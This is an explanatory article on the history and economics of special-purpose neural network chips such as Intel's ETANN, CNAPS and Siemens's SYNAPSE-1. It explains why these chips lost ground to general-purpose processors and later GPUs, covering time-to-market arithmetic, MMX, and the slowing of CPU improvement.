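# Why special-purpose neural chips struggle against general-purpose processors

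## What makes a neural chip special-purpose

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Most programmers run these networks on general-purpose processors, the programmable chips that manufacturers sell for many kinds of work. Since the 1980s, engineers have also built special-purpose neural chips, whose circuits serve mainly the arithmetic of neural networks. Most of those offered for sale lost to general-purpose processors.

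### The arithmetic of a layer

A layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list. In Hammerstrom, in *A Survey Of Bio-Inspired And Other Alternative Architectures*, a survey dated November 2007, the formula for output number j is

o_j = f(w_1j·x_1 + w_2j·x_2 + … + w_nj·x_n)

Here the x's are the inputs, w_ij is the weight (a stored number) that connects input i to output j, and f is a simple "activation function", such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The weights form a matrix, a table with one row for each output, so computing all the totals means multiplying this matrix by the vector of inputs.

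Suppose a layer has three inputs, 2, 1 and 3, and two outputs. If the weights for the first output are 0.5, −1 and 2, its total starts at 0 and becomes 1 after adding 0.5 × 2, 0 after adding −1 × 1, and 6 after adding 2 × 3. With weights of 1, 4 and −1, the total for the second output goes from 0 to 2, then 6, then 3. Neither final total is negative, so f leaves them unchanged and the layer's outputs are 6 and 3. Each of the six steps multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, an operation engineers call a multiply-accumulate. *XDANNG* (Mahini, Mahini and Ghofrani, 2009) reprints a four-line program for a whole layer, and one of those lines is the multiply-accumulate.

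A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiply-accumulates but only 1,000 uses of f. A computer that processes many input vectors together multiplies a matrix by a matrix, which repeats the multiply-accumulate step even more times.

Training, in which the computer adjusts the weights using data, adds more multiplications and additions. In the simplest learning rule, the delta rule, the computer changes each weight w_ij by α(d_j − o_j)x_i, where d_j is the target output and α sets the size of the step. Once it has the error for an output, the computer needs one multiplication and one addition per weight. Misra and Saha's (2010) survey of two decades of neural chips, *Artificial neural networks in hardware*, accordingly gives two common speed ratings: connections per second for running a network and connection updates per second for training it.

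### Why dedicated circuits are faster

On a processor with no special provision for this loop, the multiplication and the addition are a small part of the work. For every weight, the processor must also fetch and decode instructions, work out memory addresses, load the weight and the input, and check whether the loop has ended. A neural chip can overlap these steps. According to Hammerstrom, one unit of such a chip takes in a number, multiplies, adds to the running total, reads from memory and computes the next memory address in a single clock cycle. Signal processors could do a multiply-accumulate in one cycle by the late 1980s, but desktop processors did not do most of these operations at once until Intel's Pentium Pro. On many neural chips, a single instruction also drives a whole row of units, so the work of handling it is shared across the row.

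Designers also save silicon and energy by using less precise numbers. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers means combining 64 one-bit products, while multiplying two 32-bit numbers means combining 1,024, so the smaller multiplier needs far less of both. Hammerstrom puts a unit for floating-point numbers, which carry their own scale, at two to three times the size of a unit for fixed-point numbers, which are in effect whole numbers with an agreed decimal place. Neural networks tolerate the coarser arithmetic fairly well. Misra and Saha cite a statistical study by Holt and Hwang of a two-layer network, which found that 16 bits sufficed for training under certain assumptions and that at least 12 might be essential. However, fixed-point chips are harder to program. On modern chips, according to *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025), integer arithmetic can significantly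 cut the energy used for inference (running a trained network), but it needs calibration and may reduce accuracy.

Each output's total is independent of the others in its layer, so a chip can compute as many totals at once as it has units. But parallel units help only if data reaches them quickly. Mahini and colleagues describe an attempt at Louisiana State University to divide a network's layers among separate processors that exchanged messages. The parallel version ran somewhat slower than a single processor in every test, and one suspected cause was message overhead.

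A similar problem arises inside a chip. Xu and colleagues write that, for many modern workloads, moving a byte of data can take more energy than computing with it. Designers therefore put memory next to the arithmetic units. CNAPS, a neural chip that first shipped in 1991, had four kilobytes beside each of its 64 units. A network too large for such memory loses much of the benefit. Siemens's SYNAPSE-1 chip instead kept its weights in outside memory. It multiplied matrices in four-by-four blocks, so each number was used in four multiplications and the same memory traffic could supply four times as many units.

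The gain from specialization depends on the task and on the processor used for comparison. Misra and Saha report an image-processing design that ran 47 times as fast as optimized software on an Intel Core 2 Duo, a laptop processor of the time. *21st Century Computer Architecture* (2012), a white paper by computer architects, says that specialization can make a unit 100 times as energy-efficient as a general-purpose one. It adds that nobody yet knew how to get that benefit cheaply for broad classes of applications.

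### From CPU to ASIC

Processors differ in how specialized they are. The central processing unit (CPU), a computer's main processor, runs any program and is the easiest to program. A digital signal processor (DSP) gives up some of that generality for fast multiply-accumulates on sound, radio and similar signals. The graphics processing unit (GPU) has many parallel units, which were first built for rendering images, according to Communications of the ACM. The same parallelism suits neural networks. Engineers can rewire the logic of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) after manufacture, but it is slower, larger and uses more power than a chip with the same logic built in. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is the most specialized, because its designers fix its function permanently. According to *CONVOLVE* (2022), a project on chips for small devices, an ASIC accelerator can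 reach the best possible speed, area and energy use for its one hardwired algorithm.

Real chips do not always fit one category. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is manufactured as an ASIC and gets its efficiency from circuits for dense matrix arithmetic, but it is programmable within limits. This makes it more general than a chip that runs a single network and less general than a GPU. More flexible chips are also not always easier to use. An FPGA can take on almost any function, yet *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), an essay on how available hardware steers AI research, describes coding even simple algorithms for one as painful and slow. A GPU restricts the programmer to a particular style of parallel work but is still the more practical choice for most people, and *CONVOLVE* reaches roughly the same judgement.

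Hammerstrom draws the range from general-purpose to specialized chips as a line on a graph of flexibility against cost-performance, which is operations per second divided by the cost of the chip. Wiring more of an algorithm into silicon improves cost-performance but limits what else the chip can do. As manufacturers fit more transistors on a chip, the whole line shifts, so a later general-purpose chip can match the cost-performance of an older specialized one and keep its flexibility.

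Hammerstrom concedes that the graph is only a way of thinking. Flexibility has no agreed unit, the line is probably not straight, and some algorithms cannot run at every point along it. Hammerstrom also estimates a chip's cost from its area, which leaves out the expense of designing it. A small, efficient chip with few buyers can sell for more than a large one with millions of buyers. That may be why *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes the same inverse relation between performance and flexibility but finds that specialized platforms are often more expensive than mass-market general-purpose ones.

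The graph also rests on the assumption that most customers need a wide range of computations. In most systems the neural network is one component among several, so a chip that accelerates only the network leaves the other components as slow as before, which limits the overall speedup (Amdahl's law). This limit matters less to a customer who runs one enormous network all day.

### General-purpose compared with what

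"General-purpose" is a relative term, and the literature uses it inconsistently. Misra and Saha count DSPs among the general-purpose hardware that outran neural chips, while Hammerstrom cites DSPs and graphics processors as specialized chips that succeeded, because they sold in high volume. In 2025, Xu and colleagues called GPUs "general-purpose" and placed them at the opposite end of the range from ASICs, even though GPUs had by then gained some circuits for neural arithmetic. Consumer chips also mix the categories. In 2012, specialized units took up half the area of the newest iPad's main chip.

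The biggest change has been in the processors that neural chips are compared with. In the 1990s the rival was a CPU in a desktop computer or workstation. Ienne, Cornu and Kuhn (1996), in *Special-purpose digital hardware for neural networks*, ran a small neural-network problem on two commercial parallel machines. According to Misra and Saha's summary, most training runs were slower than on a serial workstation or only moderately faster. This is a weak result for the special machines, though small problems also give parallel machines the least opportunity to use their parallelism. Since about 2010 the usual rival has been a GPU, and a neural chip that would have been much faster than any CPU of its year may have little or no advantage over a GPU. A speed lead is how many times faster a special chip does the same work than the best general-purpose rival of the same date, so it is hard to interpret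 without knowing which rival was used.

### The claim

Misra and Saha end their survey with the usual explanation for the poor record of neural chips. They write that digital neural hardware tends to be more specific to particular algorithms. Designing it takes good knowledge of both the algorithms and the system, so it takes a long time to get from the start of a chip's design to its sale or use. General-purpose hardware seems to them more user-friendly, with uniform programming interfaces, and it can benefit more from advances in technology and revisions of chip architecture. They also say general-purpose hardware grew so rapidly that most neural chips never outperformed it by enough to succeed commercially.

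Misra and Saha credit the core of this to "Digital neurohardware: principles and perspectives" (their reference 259), a six-page paper that Schoenauer, Jahnke, Roth and Klar presented in Magdeburg in 1998. Mahini and colleagues had made the same points in 2009, in places almost word for word, and they also list the 1998 paper as a reference. They add that competition from general-purpose hardware is probably the toughest challenge neural hardware faces, and that the field is less commercialized than ordinary computing. Because both surveys repeat one short paper, they should count as roughly one source. However, that paper came from people with reason to hope that neural chips would succeed. Schoenauer and Klar went on to build one themselves, and in simulation their accelerator ran nearly a hundred times as fast as a workstation.

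Builders of other dedicated computers had reached similar conclusions, so the argument is not specific to neural networks. *Ianus* (2005), which describes an FPGA machine for scientific simulation, sketches the "window of competitiveness" of a dedicated computer. It names two risks of long development: the algorithms may lose their relevance, and commercial computers may catch up.

Misra and Saha thought software on ordinary machines was enough for the networks of 2010, which mostly had fewer than 10,000 neurons and needed only occasional training. Real-time image processing could already demand about 10 trillion operations a second, well beyond a PC or workstation of the day, so neural hardware could be the better buy there. They expected neural hardware to become essential once useful networks reached a million neurons or more and at least 10 billion connections. Networks with that many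 connections are now common, and they did need parallel hardware, but the chips that first took over the work were mostly GPUs rather than special-purpose neural chips.

Their passage covers time-to-market, algorithm specificity and ease of use. Two further considerations complete the usual explanation. Hammerstrom supplies Amdahl's law, and also notes that off-the-shelf chips had manufacturing volume in their favour; *21st Century Computer Architecture* puts the matter of volume in terms of one-time design costs, which are hard to recover on specialized products. Put together, the claim has five parts:

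1. General-purpose processors go on improving while engineers design a special-purpose chip, so part of its speed lead is gone by the time anyone can buy it.
2. The chip speeds up only the neural-network part of a job, and the remaining part limits the gain for the whole.
3. Its circuits suit particular algorithms, which researchers may abandon before the chip has paid for itself.
4. The cost of designing it is much the same for a thousand copies as for a million, so a maker with few customers has to recover more from each.
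5. Programmers find it harder to use than a general-purpose processor, for which they already have tools and working software.

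## The neural chips of 1986 to 1996 and how they were overtaken

Engineers began building neural chips in the late 1980s mainly because training was slow. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized back-propagation, a method that traces a network's error backwards through its layers to work out how each weight should change. It made networks with several layers practical, but Hammerstrom writes that training on large, complex data often took days.

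Dan Hammerstrom, who had founded Adaptive Solutions in 1988 to sell neural chips, estimated how long a workstation would take to run a large neural network in an article for the Office of Naval Research's *Science to Applications* (1995). A network of 100,000 units, in which most units connect to most others, has about 10 billion connections, and each connection requires one multiply-accumulate. A good workstation could simulate roughly 10 million connections a second, so one pass would take 1,000 seconds. A speech recognizer needs several passes a second. Hammerstrom thought custom chips might do this work hundreds or thousands of times faster than a workstation for about the same cost.

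The networks in use were much smaller. NetTalk, a text-to-speech network that served as the standard benchmark, had 203 inputs, 64 hidden units, 26 outputs and 14,656 connections. A workstation of the kind Hammerstrom described could run it nearly 700 times a second. Only training was slow, taking more than four hours on a Sun workstation according to the company's press release, *Adaptive Solutions Announces CNAPS System* (Haynes, 1991). In 2007, Hammerstrom conceded that the algorithms of the time did not scale well to the sizes that would have needed special hardware. He added that many people had not noticed how fast general-purpose processors were improving. Their speed was growing faster than Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, would suggest by itself.

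Designers took three approaches. Some built analog chips, which compute with voltages and currents and have most of the algorithm wired in. The best-known group was Carver Mead's at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Others built programmable digital chips best suited to neural arithmetic. The rest bought off-the-shelf signal processors and media chips, which had the advantages of high manufacturing volume and existing software. This third approach won.

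The first two approaches still attracted a good deal of money. The blog Computer Architecture Today lists 17 neural chips and machines from the period, in addition to those in a 1988 table. Their makers included Siemens, Philips, IBM, Intel and Texas Instruments.

### ETANN, Intel's analog chip

Intel's first neural chip grew out of a recruiting trip. According to the Computer History Museum, two Intel employees visited Caltech in the winter of 1987–88 and talked with Mead about neural networks. On the flight home, one of them, Bruce McCormick, had many ideas for trying them on Intel's flash memory. Intel announced the chip, the 80170, in 1989 and called it ETANN (Electrically Trainable Analog Neural Network).

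ETANN stored each weight as electric charge on a floating gate, as flash memory does. A small circuit multiplied the weight by an input voltage and produced a current proportional to the product. Currents that flow into the same wire add together, so the chip needed no adders, and an amplifier at the end of the wire applied the activation function. The chip had two grids of weights, each with 80 inputs and 64 outputs, or 10,240 weights in total. It evaluated both grids in about 5 microseconds, which is just over 2 billion connections a second.

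This speed came with about six bits of precision, and even that was hard to maintain. The multipliers were not quite linear, so their results drifted when the temperature or supply voltage changed. ETANN could not learn by itself, so an engineer either trained the network on another computer and loaded the weights, or trained with the chip "in the loop", where a computer repeatedly adjusted the weights and measured the chip's output. Training in the loop can correct for a multiplier that is always slightly off, but not for one whose error changes as the room warms up.

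Mark Holler, one of ETANN's designers, compared nine neural chips, including Intel's, in *VLSI Implementations of Learning and Memory Systems*, a review from about 1990. He wrote that none had yet proved itself in a real application. The fastest, from AT&T, reached 80 billion connections a second but accepted only one-bit inputs. Holler's main complaint was that most of the chips had far too few weights for their speed. A biological synapse handles about 100 signals a second, so a brain does about 100 operations per second for each weight it stores, while ETANN did about 195,000. Holler compared such chips to slugs crawling at the speed of sound, and did not expect them to become a big business any time soon.

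Some of the reaction outside Intel was amused. John C. Dvorak, a columnist for *PC Magazine*, visited the developers and wrote a column, reprinted in The Chip Letter's *John C. Dvorak on Intel's First Neural Network Chip*. He credited ETANN with the theoretical intelligence of a cockroach and reported being told that "Nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing". The column is partly a joke and its source is anonymous, but the Computer History Museum gives a similar account. It describes neural networks as close to a dead end for applications at the time, and the only use it mentions is an attempt to build a missile seeker around the chip.

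Intel replaced ETANN with the Ni1000, an all-digital chip that ran a different family of algorithms. Hammerstrom attributes the change to how hard the analog chip was to use. Joel Davis, who edited the Office of Naval Research issue, described similar difficulties at the time, writing in 1995 that analog networks promised very low power but were hard to mass-produce and hard to keep working across a range of temperatures and voltages. Davis thought engineers could solve these problems. Dvorak's column suggests that Intel also had no obvious customer for its fast chip, a problem that better circuits would not have fixed.

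### CNAPS, a programmable neural chip

Adaptive Solutions took the second approach. Its chip, CNAPS (Connected Network of Adaptive Processors), held 64 small 16-bit signal processors, called nodes, each with its own multiplier, adder and memory. A separate sequencer chip sent every node the same instruction on each clock cycle, an arrangement called SIMD (single instruction, multiple data).

When CNAPS runs a layer of a network, each node holds the weights for one output. The sequencer broadcasts the first input to all the nodes, and each node multiplies it by its weight for that input and adds the product to its total. On the next tick the sequencer broadcasts the second input, and so on. After 256 ticks, four chips with 256 nodes between them have processed 256 inputs and done 65,536 multiply-accumulates. Each node then looks up the value of the activation function in a small table.

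#### How fast it was

The published speeds do not quite agree. With 64 nodes each doing one multiply-accumulate per tick at 25 MHz, a chip should reach 1.6 billion a second, but Hammerstrom gives a maximum of 1.2 billion. Hammerstrom and Tahara (1991), in *CNAPS (Connected Network of Adaptive ProcessorS)*, slides from a chip conference, give 1.6 billion for 8-bit inputs and 0.8 billion when both numbers have 16 bits, because that multiplication takes two ticks. The 1.2 billion figure probably comes from a slower clock. The company's 1991 announcement credits a 256-node machine with 5.12 billion connections a second, or 1.28 billion for each 64-node chip, the rate expected at 20 MHz. TH99's hardware listing *CNAPS/PCI-XL* shows that the company later sold a card in 20, 25 and 30 MHz versions.

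The size of the speed lead matters more for what happened later, but it is harder to establish. In 2007 Hammerstrom wrote that one chip was about 1,000 times as fast as the fastest workstation of its day. His 1995 estimate that a workstation could process 10 million connections a second implies a lead of about 160. In the Office of Naval Research article, he calculated a lead of about 600 for a network with 256 inputs, 128 hidden units and 64 outputs. But he counted 73,792 steps for the workstation, and those layers need only about 41,000. Correcting this reduces the lead to roughly 370, and that lead requires two chips. For training, he wrote that four chips were almost 1,000 times as fast as a Sun Sparc2 workstation, which may be the source of his 2007 figure. Haynes, writing to sell the machine, quoted six seconds against four hours for NetTalk, a ratio of 2,400. By any of these figures,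 the lead in 1991 was very large.

#### What each choice cost

A CNAPS chip was about an inch on a side, making it one of the largest processors anyone had built. Large chips are expensive because they are more likely to contain a flaw in the silicon, and a single flaw can ruin a chip. To avoid discarding every flawed chip, Adaptive Solutions and its manufacturing partner, Inova, put 80 nodes on each one but needed only 64 to work. After testing, a laser cut the bad nodes out of the chain and disconnected their power.

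If each node had a 90 per cent chance of working, a chip with exactly 64 nodes would be perfect about once in 850 tries, while a chip with 80 would have at least 64 good nodes more than 99 times in 100. Without spare nodes, the chip would in practice have been smaller, and the Office of Naval Research article estimates that the spares roughly doubled performance for the money. Using spares also required nodes small enough that losing one mattered little, arranged in a single line so that the chip could skip a bad one.

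Keeping the nodes small required fixed-point arithmetic. Floating-point nodes would have cost more and been too large for spare nodes to be worthwhile, so Hammerstrom estimates that using fixed point improved cost-performance by almost a factor of six. He and his colleagues first simulated their target applications and found that 8 or 16 bits were enough. For NetTalk, according to Hammerstrom and Tahara, 16-bit integers did about as well as 32-bit floating point. But programmers had to keep track of the scale of every number themselves, at a time when the rest of the industry was moving to floating point.

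Each node's 4 KB of memory was on the chip for speed. At 25 MHz, 64 nodes that each read two bytes per tick need 3.2 billion bytes a second, more than any affordable connection to outside memory could supply. Adaptive Solutions also considered a cache, a small fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data, but its simulations showed that this would not help. A neural network reads its weights in one long sweep and seldom returns to the same few. Also, if each of 256 nodes has a 10 per cent chance of missing its cache on a given tick, at least one node almost always misses, and under SIMD control all the others wait for it.

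The memory on each CNAPS chip set a hard limit on the size of the network. A chip could hold 131,072 weights of 16 bits, but training needed three 16-bit numbers per connection, because each weight needed a running correction and a second copy for passing errors backwards. The lookup table also took up memory, so a chip had room for about 41,000 connections. In 1995, while CNAPS was on sale, Hammerstrom wrote that the limit had not been a major problem. In 2007 he wrote that it had significantly constrained the applications, though he still thought it unavoidable, since nobody would have built the chip without the speed.

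Broadcasting was efficient for networks in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, but it suited little else. When a network has only scattered connections, most nodes have no weight for the number on the wire and sit idle. The fast Fourier transform, a standard step in processing sound, needs pairs of nodes to swap numbers, and on a shared wire they have to take turns. So CNAPS ran a slower form of the transform that needs more arithmetic but less communication.

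Finally, the company wanted two chip engineers to be able to do the circuits, logic and layout in one year, with some extra help on the layout. This kept the nodes simple and small, but Hammerstrom says it also made the chip harder to program and inefficient at running C, the language most of the likely customers used. The company promised a C compiler in 1991, for $950, but Hammerstrom mentions the inefficiency only in his survey. In his 1995 article he lists the compiler as part of a complete software package, says he has no regrets about the major decisions, and names only small improvements for the next version, such as wider data paths on and off the chip.

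The company's reports to the US military agency that part-funded its software suggest a bigger gap than that. In June 1995, its engineers were only starting to define a library of image-processing and neural-network functions that a C programmer could call (Adaptive Solutions, 1995). The library was still in final testing in the summer of 1996, according to Henry's report for that period, *High Performance Hardware and Software for Pattern Recognition and Image Processing*. By then CNAPS had been on sale for more than four years.

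#### Selling it

Adaptive Solutions announced CNAPS in March 1991 as a desk-side machine with 256 nodes, at a list price of $55,000. Inova went out of business before the machine was ready, and Adaptive Solutions hired the four people there who had worked on the chip. Tech Monitor reported that this pushed the launch to the end of the year. The first system shipped in December 1991.

Sales were modest, according to Hammerstrom. One of the best sellers was a card that sped up Adobe Photoshop, whose filters, like neural networks, rely on long runs of multiply-accumulates. Character recognition, a more obvious market, developed slowly. Sharp and Mitsubishi announced work on reading printed Japanese with CNAPS in November 1990. By 1995 both had prototypes that recognized about 4,000 characters at several hundred a second with over 99 per cent accuracy, but neither had released a product. A medical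 company, R2 Technology, used 128 nodes to scan a large digitized mammogram in 14 seconds, which was fast enough for its needs.

The Photoshop card best shows what buyers got for their money. In 1995, the Office of Naval Research article reported that one filter on an 18-megabyte picture took about 7 seconds with a 64-node card, against 89 seconds on an Apple Power Macintosh 8100. Hammerstrom puts the usual gain at 3 to 10 times. A customer who had read about a thousandfold speed-up would therefore have seen a speed-up of about ten times. The filter combines each value with a 7-by-7 patch of its neighbours, so it needs about 880 million multiply-accumulates, which the chip could in principle do in a little over half a second. Most of the 7 seconds went on something else, and Hammerstrom later blamed the slow path for moving data on and off the card.

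### SYNAPSE-1 and the reuse of weights

Ulrich Ramacher's group at Siemens in Munich built SYNAPSE-1 around a processor called the MA16, which used 16-bit fixed-point arithmetic, as CNAPS did. CNAPS stored its weights on the chip, but SYNAPSE-1 kept them in external memory, so it could hold far larger networks. The first machine, which ran from the autumn of 1992, had room for 128 megabytes of weights, about 500 times as much as a CNAPS chip.

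Off-chip memory is slow, so the designers had the chip multiply in four-by-four blocks, which use each weight four times per fetch. The four columns of inputs in a block are in effect four different examples that the network processes together.

SYNAPSE-1 had eight MA16s in two rows of four. Both rows received the same stream of weights but worked on different inputs, which again doubled the number of times each weight was used, to eight. The machine's memory delivered 1.28 billion bytes, or 640 million weights, a second, enough for about 5 billion connections a second.

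The gain depends on having a batch of examples to process at once. A training run has plenty, but a machine that must respond to each camera frame as it arrives may not. Hammerstrom calls the design a matrix-multiplication algorithm mapped into silicon and notes that it reached full speed only on that kind of work. He had made a similar criticism in 1995, when he was a competitor.

Holler had asked for a machine with a billion connections a second and 10 million weights, and had argued that vision and speech would need around 100 connections a second for each weight. SYNAPSE-1 beat the first two figures several times over and came close to the third, at about 76, but it still lost to microprocessors and signal processors. A shortage of memory was a real fault in ETANN and a nuisance in CNAPS, but fixing it was not enough to win a market.

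### MMX and the "silicon steam roller"

Hammerstrom uses an industry phrase, the "silicon steam roller", for the steady advance of desktop processors. In the mid-1990s their performance was doubling every 18 to 24 months, and their makers were also using the extra transistors to take over jobs once done by separate chips, such as floating-point arithmetic, which had needed its own coprocessor. Adaptive Solutions anticipated this advance and planned to stay ahead by making CNAPS flexible enough to do most of a customer's job and specialized enough to be worth buying. It aimed for about 100 times the cost-performance of the best conventional processors. According to Hammerstrom, desktop processors advanced much faster than anyone at the company had expected.

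General-purpose processors also absorbed the neural chips' own speciality. Intel added a set of instructions called MMX to its Pentium processors, which brought the SIMD method of CNAPS to the desktop on a small scale. An ordinary instruction adds or multiplies one pair of numbers, while an MMX instruction treats a 64-bit register, one of the processor's internal storage slots, as eight 8-bit or four 16-bit numbers and works on all of them together. One MMX instruction multiplies four pairs of 16-bit numbers and adds the products two by two, which is most of a multiply-accumulate.

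The first Pentiums with MMX ran at up to 200 MHz. If a 200 MHz chip finished one MMX instruction of four 16-bit multiplications every clock cycle, it would do 800 million multiplications a second. Hammerstrom and Tahara had given the same rate for a CNAPS chip at that precision five years earlier. In practice the Pentium would often have been slower, because it had to wait for data from memory, and CNAPS was still twice as fast on 8-bit inputs. But MMX came with the computer, while CNAPS users had to buy a separate board and learn to program it.

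Hammerstrom argues that additions to general-purpose processors, such as MMX, for the most part killed the commercial neural chips. The chips' lead had already shrunk so much that a coprocessor board was hard to justify, and MMX reduced it further. He admits that the first version of MMX was incomplete and not very easy to use, though Intel soon improved it. By his account, customers saw MMX coming in 1996 and stopped buying neural chips, although Intel did not sell a Pentium with MMX until January 1997.

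Documents from 1996 make the end look less sudden. Henry reports that between June and August, Adaptive Solutions was still shipping its CNAPS board for PCs and had received the first samples of a new version of the chip from the factory, which Sharp now owned. Henry was writing to a funder, so he had good reason to sound optimistic, and he listed "none" under "issues and concerns". But the company was still testing a new chip and had not given up, so if buyers did stop in 1996, it was probably late in the year.

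MMX also deserves only part of the credit. Hammerstrom's best comparison for the Photoshop card was with a Power Macintosh, which did not use an Intel processor and so gained nothing from MMX. The card was 3 to 10 times faster in 1995, but with processor speed doubling every 18 to 24 months, a threefold lead would last only two or three years. For Macintosh users, this ordinary improvement was enough to explain a decision not to buy the card.

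This account comes mainly from Hammerstrom, who founded one of the companies that lost and was looking back more than ten years later. He may have found it comfortable to blame an unstoppable outside force. But he does not attribute the loss only to the "steam roller" of general-purpose processors. He also blames the narrowness of the neural chips, and a contemporary source supports him on this. Davis's introduction to the 1995 Office of Naval Research issue observed that the neural networks then in use were one part of a larger system. It gave the example of commercial text-reading programs, which used a neural network to classify characters and conventional software for the rest. Ienne's speed tests, published in 1996, supported the same conclusion for small problems.

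### The niches that survived

Signal processors came under the same pressure as neural chips but survived. Hammerstrom attributes this to the software customers had already written for them and their very low power use, which mattered in mobile phones and music players. The neural chips that lasted also tended to be used where a desktop processor was too large, responded too slowly or consumed too much power.

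The most successful product of the analog work was the laptop touch pad. Synaptics, which used the low-power circuits Mead's group had developed, made the first ones. A touch pad is not a neural network in any strong sense, but it does what those circuits were good at, turning faint, messy sensor signals into something a computer can use. Sensory sold speech-recognition chips, and Nestor, which had worked with Intel on the Ni1000, sold systems for monitoring road traffic. IBM lost interest in its small ZISC chip, but the chip was still the main product of General Vision, a California company, in 2007.

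Misra and Saha list CNAPS boards among the equipment of H1, a particle physics experiment that studied collisions between electrons and protons. The collisions happened far too often to record them all, so the experiment needed hardware that could decide which ones to keep while the data was still arriving.

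## Time-to-market: how long a speed lead lasts

A neural chip's speed is fixed once its design is finished, but competing processors keep improving. Hammerstrom attributes the fall of CNAPS mainly to this. How long a chip stays ahead depends on how fast those processors improve and on its time-to-market, the time from the start of its design to its sale or use.

### The arithmetic of the race

Suppose engineers plan a chip that would be S times as fast as the best general-purpose rival on sale when they begin. Designing it takes D months, and the rival doubles in speed every T months. After t months the rival is 2^(t/T) times as fast as it was at the start, so the planned lead has shrunk to

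S / 2^(t/T)

The chip goes on sale after D months, so its lead at launch is S / 2^(D/T). The rival draws level when 2^(t/T) equals S, which happens after T·log2(S) months, where log2(S) is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to S. Customers cannot buy the chip for the first D of those months. After launch, the lead therefore lasts

T·log2(S) − D months.

If a chip takes 36 months to design and its rival doubles in speed every 18 months, the rival becomes four times as fast before the chip launches. A chip planned to be 10 times as fast as the rival was when design began is therefore 2.5 times as fast at launch. The rival needs about 3.3 doublings, or 60 months, to become 10 times as fast, so the company has about 24 months after launch to sell the chip before the rival catches up. A chip planned with a fourfold lead would have no lead at launch.

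Because of the logarithm, extra speed extends the lead only a little. Doubling S makes it last 18 months longer, and so does finishing the design 18 months sooner. Engineers who spend an extra 18 months making the chip twice as fast gain nothing, since the rival has also doubled in speed by then. For the same reason, a six-month delay reduces the speed lead at launch by about a fifth.

A speed lead lasts much longer if the rival improves slowly. At 8 per cent a year, a processor takes about nine years to double in speed. The same chip would launch 7.9 times as fast as its rival and stay ahead for about 27 years, so it would be retired before the rival caught up.

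### Why CPUs improved so quickly, and why they slowed

General-purpose products do not always win such races. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, compare processors with electric motors. In 1917 a sewing machine with a built-in motor cost $35, more than a quarter of an average household's monthly income. The Hamilton-Beach Company sold a separate, general-purpose motor for $11.50 that could drive several appliances. But manufacturers went on to build a different motor into each appliance. Thompson and Spanuth attribute the difference to performance per dollar, which never improved quickly in universal motors but improved exponentially in processors.

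Two trends drove that improvement. The first was Moore's law. Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Designers used the extra transistors to make processors do more work at once.

The second was Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. A transistor made 30 per cent smaller in each direction takes up about half the area, can switch about 40 per cent faster and can run on a voltage 30 per cent lower. Its power use is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it must move for each volt), the square of the voltage, and the switching rate. These change by factors of about 0.7, 0.49 and 1.43, so the smaller transistor uses about half the power. Two new transistors therefore fit in the space of one old one and together use about the same power, though each runs faster.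 For decades this let manufacturers raise clock speeds with each generation without chips getting much hotter for their size.

*The Future of Microprocessors* attributes a thousandfold gain in performance over 20 years, or a doubling every two years, to transistor speed, energy scaling and better processor designs. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) gives more detailed figures from 5,052 results on SPEC, an industry-standard set of speed tests. Between 1996 and 2004, mainstream desktop processors became 28 times as fast at integer work, doubling in speed about every 20 months. Their floating-point speed grew by 64 per cent a year, doubling in less than 17 months. The trend line is rough because the blogger who compiled the results drew it by eye, but it fits the 18 to 24 months that Hammerstrom gives for the mid-1990s. An 18-month doubling is therefore a fair assumption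 for the decade in which the first neural chips failed.

Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s, according to *Arch2030* (Ceze, Hill and Wenisch, 2016). Engineers could not keep lowering the voltage, because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when off. Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip, but could no longer run them all faster within the same power limit. *The Future of Computing Performance* (National Academies, 2011) describes higher clock rates as economically questionable because of the power they need. Clock rates reached 3 to 4 GHz by the early 2000s and have not improved in nearly two decades, according to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026).

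Designers had also gained speed by making processors run several instructions from a single program at the same time. Hammerstrom wrote in 2007 that this approach had limits and became exponentially more expensive. Manufacturers began putting several processors, called cores, on one chip instead, which helps only if programmers can divide the work among them.

Estimates of the slowdown differ. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* finds that single-thread speed, the speed of a program that runs as one sequence of instructions, still grew by 21 per cent a year from 2004 to early 2012. It also mentions a lower estimate of about 5 per cent from Bill Dally of Nvidia, which sells GPUs and benefits if people think CPUs have stalled. The computer architect David Patterson gave a figure of 3 per cent for the latest year in the abstract of a 2018 talk. Katti and colleagues write that single-thread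 speed rose nearly a thousandfold between the late 1980s and 2010 and has been essentially flat since. Growth of a few per cent a year is hard to see on a graph that covers a thousandfold rise, so the last three estimates may not conflict. Thompson and Spanuth report a similar slowdown in performance per dollar, which grew by 48 per cent a year from 2000 to 2004 but by less than 10 per cent a year after 2008.

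### Did the slowdown remove the pressure?

If CPUs barely improve, a special-purpose chip has plenty of time to earn back its cost. In the formula, a CPU that improves by 8 per cent a year gives the tenfold chip a 27-year lead. Thompson and Spanuth argue that slower progress makes specialized processors more attractive, because their one-time jump in performance then "provides an advantage for longer". Ceze and colleagues add that specialized hardware can be up to 10,000 times as energy-efficient per operation as software on a general-purpose chip. They also thought improving a few general-purpose platforms could no longer meet the demands of new applications.

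The single-thread figures exaggerate the slowdown for neural networks, though, because programmers can easily divide a layer's multiply-accumulates among many cores. According to Katti and colleagues, recent processors have 16, 32 or more cores. CPUs therefore kept getting faster at this work after their single-thread speed levelled off.

A stronger reply is that special-purpose chips now usually compete with GPUs, whose parallel design lets them keep benefiting from extra transistors even when clock rates stop rising. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, finds that the speed of AI hardware on 16-bit floating-point numbers has grown by 36 per cent a year, doubling every 2.3 years.

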